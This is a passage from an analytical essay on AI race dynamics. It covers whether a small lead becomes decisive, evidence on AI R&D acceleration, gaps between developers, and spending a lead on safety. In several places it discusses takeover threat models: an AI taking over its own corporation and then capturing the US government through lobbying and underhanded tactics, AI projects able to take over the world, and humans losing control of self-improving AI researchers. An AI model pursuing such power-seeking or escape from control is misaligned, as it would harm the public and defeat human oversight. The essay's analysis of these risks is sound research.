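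Gan also tried different lengths of takeoff. When the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes the assumed research share the laboratories' best choice. But when Gan kept the strength of competition the same, a shorter takeoff made the laboratories race even faster, so a fast takeoff doesn't remove the incentive to race.

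## When does a small lead become a decisive one?

A race is most dangerous when the winner takes everything, which requires a large enough lead. A fast takeoff doesn't guarantee such a lead, because it also depends on how far apart the developers start. For example, two laboratories might each need six months to go from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. If one starts a week after the other, both soon have extremely powerful AI. If it starts five months after, it still has little more than human-level AI when its rival has nearly finished.

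The speed of AI progress matters because it changes how much of an advantage a given delay gives the leader. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose proponents believe that once AI does the AI research, any gap between the leader and everyone else can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. Whether they are right depends on how one measures the gap and on who benefits from the faster research.

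### A thirty-year lead in three years or less

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could come to dominate even without a sudden jump. Kokotajlo assumed Christiano's forecast of a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", which he called a soft takeoff. Under that assumption, he estimated at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would be *able* to take over the world.

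Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when iron-hulled steamships arrived. Kokotajlo guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. If technology moves ten times as fast, a three-year lead should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then. At 100 times the speed, a lead of less than four months would be enough.

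These comparisons tend to overstate the newer side's advantage, because the tanks of 1939 might well have run out of fuel in a world that didn't yet produce enough of it. They also involve whole countries, whereas a company sent back 30 years would have far better products than its competitors but no army.

The second step is to explain how a project could get so far ahead. In Kokotajlo's model, every project discovers innovations and decides whether to publish them. The leader uses its own secrets plus whatever others publish, so it can pull away from each rival without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Leaks and spying might slow the leader, but Kokotajlo expects them to stay near their present rate because people and institutions will not speed up much. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build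 a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery to itself, but an economy leaks far more than one company does. The leader would also need money, which Kokotajlo thinks investors or a government could provide for about five years.

In the resulting story, the leading companies "go quiet", and the first of them has a one-year lead. Spying, leaks and sales cut the lead to six months, which Kokotajlo equates with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. The range should be 5 to 50 years, which is six months at 10 to 100 times the speed. A six-month lead reaches the 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

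### Leads in ideas and leads in clock time

A few months after writing the 2019 post, Kokotajlo noticed a more serious mistake. He had confused a lead measured in unshared ideas with a lead measured in clock time, which is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current position. He later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage).

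Suppose a leader has 100 ideas that it hasn't shared, and each rival finds 100 new ideas a month. The leader is one month ahead. If shared progress then raises everyone's rate to 1,000 ideas a month, the leader still has its 100 extra ideas, but a rival can find that many in about three days.

The result is different if each developer's own AI provides the acceleration and nobody shares it. A follower might be three months, or 300 ideas, behind when the leader's AI becomes good enough to speed up the leader's research tenfold. The leader then finds 3,000 ideas in the next three months. The follower finds 300 in that time, reaches the point where the leader sped up, and speeds up too. It is still three months behind, but three months now brings as much progress as 30 months did at the old pace. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway. The distance between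 them grows, but the car that started three seconds later stays three seconds behind.

Kokotajlo thinks a mixture is more realistic, with perhaps 90% of the leader's new ideas coming from public discoveries. For example, each developer might at first get 90 public ideas a month and find 10 of its own. Public ideas then rise to 900 a month for everyone. Each developer's own research also speeds up tenfold, but only once the developer knows as much as the leader did when the acceleration began. The follower reaches that point in about ten days.

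| Who benefits from the acceleration | Lead in ideas | Lead in clock time | The same lead at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 300 | 3 months | 3 months |
| Everyone equally | 300 | 9 days | 3 months |
| 90% shared, 10% private | About 330 | About 10 days | 3.3 months |
| Each developer privately | 3,000 | 3 months | 30 months |

Acceleration strongly favors concentration only when it is private. Kokotajlo concluded that when most progress is shared, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century. By Kokotajlo's yardstick, a decisive lead is 30 years, so even 30 months falls far short. A three-month lead becomes decisive when research is 120 times as fast, and a one-year lead when it is 30 times as fast.

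One reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on ideas rather than clock time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and admitted that the model was a bit janky. The question is a good one because when everyone speeds up, the leader keeps its 300 ideas and has about the same edge as before, which was too small for conquest.

The retraction therefore leaves open the possibility of a decisive advantage in a soft takeoff. Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get one. He dropped the idea that speed alone would be enough, because the leader also has to keep a large part of the acceleration to itself.

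### What widens a lead

The most obvious way to keep acceleration private is to use automated researchers without releasing them. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI can do all AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. A developer that reaches this point first and keeps the systems in-house is in the bottom row of the table.

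In an exchange with Kokotajlo about *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson estimated that a six-month lead during a rapid software-driven takeoff could amount to a millionfold difference in effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency). He thought this might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. These are rough guesses, and they take the pace of takeoff from a scenario.

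Computing power can widen or narrow a lead. A leader with impressive demonstrations can attract more investment, buy more chips and run more automated researchers. But the follower may already have more chips, which could let it progress faster than the leader. Kokotajlo imagined Israel six months ahead of the United States but with less than a tenth of the computing power, and conceded that the United States would probably catch up quite fast.

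Hoarding is also expensive, because a developer that won't sell its best technology loses revenue that its competitors can spend on chips and research. It can keep some of that revenue by selling answers and services without revealing how they work, which makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it.

### What narrows it

Rivals can learn a lot from a product and its publicity. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model that performed better when given more computing time for each answer. Just announcing it, with a graph of this effect, made similar systems much easier to build. Competitors can also pay to use a model and train their own on its outputs, which is known as distillation. Davidson suspects that selling and publishing spread more technology than spying and hacking do.

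Customers may not need to copy the model. In *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, Whitfill imagines OpenAI using GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without paying to develop the two models before it. This works only if OpenAI sells a model close to its best and can't stop that model from helping competitors. If OpenAI keeps its best model internal, the follower has to use an older one.

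Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about whether copying would speed up along with invention. Davidson saw no reason why AI that designs technology 100 times as fast wouldn't also reverse-engineer it that much faster. Kokotajlo replied that people without such AI would still take months to dissect a product, which would be obsolete by the time they finished. Davidson turned out to be picturing followers with comparable AI, and Kokotajlo followers without it. Kokotajlo also expects theft to become harder once AI replaces a laboratory's staff, since hardly any humans would know the laboratory's secrets.

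The speed at which a follower copies the leader can determine whether a small lead becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower that starts six months behind, with copying closing a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month. If that fraction is 10% and nothing else changes the gap, copying closes about 98% of it in three years but only 27% in three months. A short takeoff therefore protects the leader if copying stays at human speed. If copying also becomes ten times as fast, it closes about 96% of the gap in three months, and the leader loses most of that protection.

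Diminishing returns help followers too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback loop with progress that gets harder as capability rises, and with a delay before better AI makes research more productive. The leader reaches the hard problems first. Suppose that, after the burst of private acceleration, research slows to 10 ideas a month. A follower three months behind on the same path will eventually be only 30 ideas behind, instead of 3,000. The lead is still three months, but it is almost worthless unless the leader used it while the gap in ideas was large.

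### Do leads fade or compound?

Historical precedent favors the followers. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an article about a RAND study of the same name, points out that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded. In the study, Sytsma (2026) examines what would have to be different for AI by simulating 4,000 contests between two economic blocs, with the leader starting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months ahead.

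About a fifth of the contests tended back toward parity whether the head start lasted three months or two years. A longer head start mainly widened the gap where the blocs were already diverging. When investment adjusted quickly, the share of contests in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years rose from 46% to 62%.

Of the contests that reached this hundredfold gap, 96% included a technology gap that widened itself, as in an intelligence explosion. This result isn't a forecast. Sytsma sampled the strength of this feedback uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, where negative values mean that a technology gap tends to close and positive values mean that it widens itself. More than 60% of that range is positive, so the choice of range made most contests likely to diverge. Sytsma also assumed that the AI works reliably and stays under control.

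The more interesting result is that a lead can compound even when technology spreads to rivals. Using AI widely produces experience that improves it, and better AI gets more use. If hardware is plentiful, this loop makes the lead grow when

βρ > λₓλ_z,

where β is how strongly use improves the technology, ρ is how strongly better technology increases use, and λₓ and λ_z are the rates at which leads in technology and in use would fade by themselves. If both leads fade at a rate of 0.2 a year and both feedback strengths are 0.3, then 0.09 is greater than 0.04 and the lead grows. Selling AI can therefore widen a lead as well as narrow it.

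This loop alone produced 2 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps, because the leader usually ran short of hardware. Another 80 came from leaders that spent their extra income on hardware. Followers could also recover from further behind when there was no intelligence explosion. When the leader was already five times as rich, a strong effort to restrict its technology and hardware prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of cases with one.

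### Software, chips and the industrial base

How much a leader can keep private depends on what an intelligence explosion requires. In 2025 Forethought classified intelligence explosions by how much of the economy takes part in the feedback loop.

In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves algorithms and training methods while running on existing chips. This requires no new factories, so it could happen quickly inside one company's data centers. That makes it the type of intelligence explosion most likely to concentrate power, at least among developers that already have a lot of computing power.

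If AI also has to improve chip technology, the leader needs outside help. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures many of those chips. Davidson thinks such firms could demand a large share of the profits, because ASML could wait six months and deal with the second-place developer. Kokotajlo doubts that this would hold back a company with superintelligent AI, which could steal ASML's data, hire away its employees, or pay its suppliers to switch customers and then build the machines itself. Even so, the leader would need more people's cooperation than in a software explosion, and more people would learn how its technology works.

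The broadest type involves the whole industrial base, with AI and robots building more chip factories, power stations, mines and robots. It needs land, energy and raw materials, and at first human workers and existing factories. No single country has most of these, so Davidson expects most of the new manufacturing to happen outside the United States even if it leads in AI. For example, German workers might turn a car plant into a robot factory by following instructions from American AI. Power would be more widely spread, though mostly among countries with a lot of industry.

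An explosion could begin in software and then move to industry. Davidson points out that if software progress levels off while industrial growth still has years to go, followers will get AI about as good as the leader's and have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the two stages to overlap, so that the leader controls more than half of the economy that matters for further growth before anyone closes a six-month gap. They mainly disagree about how fast machines can build more machines. Davidson initially estimated a doubling time of about a year, and at that rate a leader would have little more after six months than it started with.

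### States and companies

Christiano finds a decisive advantage more plausible for states than for companies. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes him as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerates. A state already has an army and a large share of the world's resources, and it can tax the whole economy to pay for a secret project, which a company can't do.

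In the discussion of KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a reading group on Bostrom's book, Christiano argued that a smaller group would struggle to gain a decisive lead. A project with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. At 10,000 times, it would produce only a modest fraction of world output. A government would probably seize the project long before it could take control of the world's resources. Christiano allowed for an exception if the value of AI research rose so suddenly that a company's share of the world's resources jumped from 0.01% to 90%.

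Davidson's work on economic growth gives a state a possible route that doesn't require a war. Suppose that output follows

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start and k sets the pace, so larger economies grow faster. Two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, don't trade, and have k = 0.01 per year. After 40 years the larger economy is 6 times the size of the smaller one, and after 49 years it is 51 times the size. Trade weakens this effect, because smaller countries can grow together as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so it would first have to reach more than half, or find allies. It would also have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales that spread the technology. Davidson thinks this would take a large coordinated effort.

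A company might find it easier to refuse such sales, because it has one management instead of many competing firms, but it would start out much smaller than the rest of the world. In Davidson's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and equipment, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's stock doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion in nine months. If it doubles once a year, the company would need more than eight and a half years to overtake the rest of the world, even if the rest of the world didn't grow, and it would probably lose its monopoly well before then. Davidson considered it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a company would overtake the rest of the world, and more plausible if a software explosion came first.

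Kokotajlo replies to Christiano that a company doesn't have to defeat a state if it can gain control of it. The *Review* describes a scenario in which a corporation takes over the US government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and perhaps some underhanded tactics, usually after its own AI has taken over the corporation. Small groups have often gained control of much larger ones, so this is a reasonable answer to an argument about size. It also makes the 30-year yardstick less relevant, because persuading or deceiving officials doesn't require better weapons than the government has.

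But capture depends on people, and a government that notices the attempt can still send in the police. Rival developers would have good reason to alert it. The company would have a much better chance if the government already relied on the company's AI for advice and day-to-day administration, as it might if displacement had begun years before takeoff.

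## Is AI progress gradual, and are the leading developers close together?

The value of a lead depends on how fast research is speeding up and how many months separate the leading developers. As of late 2026, outsiders can roughly estimate both. Research has sped up at one leading company and probably at others, and the best public models from different companies are very close. Most of this evidence comes from before takeoff, which begins only when AI reaches about human-level ability.

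### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most detailed evidence on pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave it eleven weeks of access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

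The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

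The lower figure has another possible explanation. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If the whole industry had sped up twice, it would now be moving four times as fast as it originally was, but each company seems to have sped up only once. Anthropic may therefore have been late to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, the training stage in which models learn by trial and error. This is a good reason not to apply Anthropic's doubling to the whole industry.

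It is also unclear whether the change was a jump or a steeper slope. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concedes that public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with no other change in pace. Anthropic's unreleased models are hard to reconcile with that reading. A user who redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that the data fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. Anthropic's progress may therefore have been partly discontinuous, but on neither reading did AI go from ordinary to overwhelming in one step.

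METR guesses that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the redactions protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. The public evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but the claim that AI caused most of it depends on METR's judgment.

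### OpenAI's falling loss

A second sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) studied it in a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

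A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests an ordinary explanation for the fast fall in loss. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, in about March 2026, it produced a model nicknamed Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After that, the company could quickly train several larger models on computing power it had already built up. The commenter isn't certain of this explanation but calls it the hypothesis to beat. It fits the timing well and can be tested. If it is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, the fast decline is more likely to continue.

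Loss is also an incomplete measure of what AI can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Anthropic published its own loss curve, notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A company can therefore make large gains while its loss barely changes, and a sevenfold speedup in loss doesn't imply a sevenfold speedup in capability.

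### What a doubled pace implies

An intelligence explosion requires a speedup that keeps growing as better AI does more of the research. A doubled pace on one date can't show whether the speedup is growing. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as before. The table shows how many months each of the next four "old years" of progress would take, where an old year is the amount of progress that used to take a year.

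| What happens to the pace | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays doubled | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 months |
| It doubles again after each old year | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 11.25 months |
| Half of the extra speed disappears after each old year | 6 | 8 | 9.6 | 10.7 | 34.3 months |

All three rows start at double the old pace. In the second row, each year's worth of progress at the old pace takes half as long as the one before, so any number of those years would fit into 12 months. This can't literally happen, but it shows why Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year.

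Cotra also explains why doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. AI improves through better methods and more computing power for training. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and computing power still contributes one, better methods have to contribute three to double the total from two to four. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, the rate at which researchers improve methods grows with the square root of labor, so tripling that rate takes nine times the labor. Cotra puts the required productivity gain at about four to nine times at the start. She guesses that it is now about ten times, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

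These figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that AI already helps researchers a great deal. Acceleration could still stall, because on the same assumptions, going from twice to four times the original pace would require better methods to contribute seven units instead of three. That takes 49 times the original labor, more than five times what the first doubling took, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI labor might grow that quickly, since a developer can copy and improve its AI researchers. If it doesn't, the pace could stay near double for years.

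In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### The forecast for 2027

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened so far in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable quantities were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. For example, the scenario expected AI to score 85% on a test of software repairs by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized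 revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

At 65% of the predicted speed, the takeoff in *AI 2027* would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With slower growth in computing power and staff included, the group's model gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030. A scenario that predicted too much progress for 2025 could therefore still be only a couple of years early about takeoff.

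The forecasters became much more confident in an early date after METR's assessment. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI is making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of the scenario. This is consistent with the earlier grades, because those covered many quantities in 2025 and the newer comparison covers only how much AI speeds up AI progress.

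All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly when a company would rather use only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Their methods give somewhat different dates. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulated histories that match the 1.7-times estimate. Several of these methods use Anthropic data, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks.

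Less than three months earlier, the group had put the chance of a speedup this large by November 2026 below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of its model. Such a surprise could mean that the model was wrong or that the new estimate is too high. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an assessment like METR's has an 80% chance of finding a speedup this large if it is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. A positive finding would then raise the probability that the speedup is real from 4% to only 25%. The forecasters may have had good reason to distrust their old model, but a redacted report alone shouldn't settle the matter.

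### Possible bottlenecks

The main reason to doubt a rapid takeoff is that AI remains much better at tasks with checkable answers than at deciding what is worth doing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would be a serious problem in a feedback loop where AI chooses which AI research to build on.

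METR found a similar weakness, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Meanwhile, the length of coding and similar tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take people, had been doubling every four months.

But AI can speed up research without replacing researchers. If it does the programming and runs the experiments, people can spend more of their time on judgment. The speedup levels off once judgment takes up most of the remaining time. If AI made 90% of a researcher's work instantaneous and left the other 10% unchanged, the researcher would be ten times as fast, and improving the automated part further wouldn't help. This fits Bot Mutiny's summary that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the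 most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers see early signs that this could change.

People disagree about how much of AI research has checkable answers. Cindy Wu argues that the hard part is turning a vague goal into a measurement that an AI can't game. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research already has good measurements, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it learns a new video game. Wu also thinks that good data is harder to automate than Patel assumes. Patel cites his study with a Princeton student, which found that data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than model design did. Much of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which an AI researcher can do without expertise in other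 fields. Patel's answer is fairly convincing for pretraining, but less so for work like designing evaluations, which has no automatic test of whether the result is useful.

Computing power may be a harder limit, since experiments have to run on real chips. Cotra's calculation assumes that researchers can partly make up for scarce computing power by working harder. If they mostly can't, additional AI labor soon stops helping. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so the public can't judge how well supported that conclusion is.

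### How close are the developers?

The best public models are nearly tied. According to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead is roughly four months of progress. But by November 17 Epoch had found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record. OpenAI could hardly have caught up by copying in so few days, so the two companies were probably developing models of similar strength at the same time.

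Developers that tie on this index can still differ on other measures, as the 17-point gap on Epoch's own work tasks shows. If such tasks are a better guide to research ability than benchmarks are, Anthropic may have a meaningful advantage in the ability that would matter most for an intelligence explosion. One set of tasks from one organization isn't enough to establish this.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are somewhat further behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on December 3. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap also varies by ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), Epoch found a larger gap in cybersecurity.

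A lead of a few months is still small. Even at twice the old pace, a three-month lead equals only six months of progress at the old pace, far short of the 30 years Kokotajlo uses as a yardstick for a decisive lead.

China is weaker in computing power than in published models. Epoch's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger site, one of China's largest AI data centers, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It adds that China has plenty of energy but that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the difference between the two countries' totals, but it suggests that Chinese developers would struggle to run as many automated researchers as American ones. A three-month gap could then grow during a software intelligence explosion,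 even if Chinese researchers were just as good.

Theft could instead narrow the gap between American and Chinese developers. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A stolen model would save China the time needed to develop it, but China would still have fewer chips to run it on.

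### What public comparisons miss

All of these gaps concern models that people outside the companies can use. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. If this is right, a tie between public models is weak evidence about who is ahead. One company might release a model a month after training it, while another spends seven months on safety tests. If their public models are equally good and come out on the same day, the second company is six months ahead, but its longer testing hides the lead.

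The same problem affects the three-month gap to open-weight models. If the leading companies keep their best models private for four months, an open-weight developer that releases its own immediately is seven months behind their internal work. The open-weight developer might also have better unreleased models, which would make the gap smaller.

Internal models aren't always far ahead, though. *dprkay's Shortform* notes that two of the unreleased models in METR's graph have the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. These may be different versions of the public models. The Axios report relies on employees, who know much more than outsiders but may describe what they find most alarming. Outsiders can't tell whether the hidden lead is three weeks or a year without scores for each company's best internal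 model.

The companies may not know how close together they are. Pachocki writes that publishing OpenAI's loss record gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, and Anthropic redacted findings that it thought could help its rivals. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, not knowing where rivals stand can make developers more or less careful, depending on what they know about their own position. The secrecy also suggests that some of the acceleration isn't shared with rivals, which favors whoever is ahead.

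### Fast and multipolar, for now

On balance, the evidence fits a fast run-up to takeoff with several competing developers better than a gradual run-up or a race that one developer has already won. At least two companies are close together in the lead, others are months behind, and progress at one of the leaders has roughly doubled in speed. Progress seems mostly continuous, with possible jumps at individual companies. The race account is most plausible under these conditions, which also leave displacement less time to finish before takeoff, although displacement may already have begun. The evidence on pace is weaker than the evidence on the number of developers, because several bottlenecks could still stretch takeoff over many years.

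A second assessment of Anthropic in mid-2027 could help distinguish between these possibilities. If progress were still about twice as fast as before October 2025, there would be little sign of an explosion. If it were four or eight times as fast, the feedback would be strong and a takeoff of about a year or less would be much more likely. A modest change would be hard to detect because METR's current range is already 1.3 to 3. Another important sign would be automated researchers that could choose good projects and recognize work better than their own, because they would remove the bottleneck that Epoch's tests found.

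If one developer were becoming dominant, the first sign would probably be that a rival took longer each time to match its models, including the internal models at both companies. If a company stopped selling its best systems but kept buying chips for its own research, its lead might appear to shrink on public benchmarks while actually growing. Such a change would be much easier to see if companies regularly disclosed their internal capability scores and computing power. Loss curves would help less, since a company could pull ahead through reinforcement learning without any change in its loss.

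## What changes if one developer gains a decisive lead?

If one developer got so far ahead that nobody could catch it, the rivalry that makes developers cut corners in the race account would disappear. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a large enough lead takes full precautions, because it can do so and still win. The displacement account would also be somewhat weaker. A government with no serious rivals doesn't have to automate its army to keep up, and it can tell companies to slow down without worrying about foreign competitors.

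Bostrom calls the extreme case a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This could be a dictator, a superintelligent AI or a democratic world government. It needn't run people's daily lives, but it must be able to defeat threats to its authority and settle the largest disputes. A singleton could ban arms races, as national governments ban private armies. It could also limit how quickly AI replaces people, and companies couldn't escape the limit by moving to a country with looser rules.

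A wise singleton would therefore come close to solving the coordination problem. The doubts are about how anyone could establish one safely and who would be in charge afterwards.

### Spending a lead on safety

A developer can benefit from a lead that is far too small to give it control of the world. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should keep a healthy lead over China so that it could "cash in" part of that lead during an intelligence explosion and use the time for alignment.

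In a simple model by Carlsmith, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to argue against racing, a developer's *capability frontier* is the level of AI it has built, and its *safety range* is the level it can build and use safely. When the frontier is about to leave the safety range, the developer has to pause until safety research catches up. A developer with a one-week lead can pause only briefly without losing its lead, but one with a six-month lead can pause for most of six months.

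Those months could matter a great deal if much faster AI researchers spend them on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point about racing. If it doubles the speed of development, developers replace each generation of AI twice as soon, so they have half as long to use it for safety research.

Each month the leading developer uses for safety work shortens its lead by a month. If it needs to stay four months ahead to dominate its rival, a six-month lead leaves two months for safety. If it uses all six, the rival catches up, and both developers then have much more dangerous AI than before.

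The plan also requires the leader to know that it is ahead, which is hard when companies hide their best models. The leader must then protect its lead, much of which it could lose in a day if a spy copied a finished model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at about level two or three, and doubt that a few months of quick fixes would get them to four or five.

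The leader must also be willing to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh found that even a monopolist may accept some risk of disaster for profit. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that Aschenbrenner assumed the US government would care about safety once it was ahead. They see little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

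Finally, the AI has to stay under control throughout. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person and together designing their own successors. They think that people who started this process at full speed would probably lose control of it. The leading developer could run the process more slowly, but it would still rely on AI for much of the safety research and might not know whether it could trust the results.

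If each of these four conditions had a 75% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold only about 32% of the time, so a lead is useful for safety but far from a guarantee of it.

### Rivals who expect to lose

A lead may be most dangerous just before it becomes decisive, because rivals can see what is coming and still have time to act. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act because they have a strong reason to disable the leading state's AI project. If that state loses control of its AI, everyone may die, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which a nuclear attack by either side would have destroyed both.

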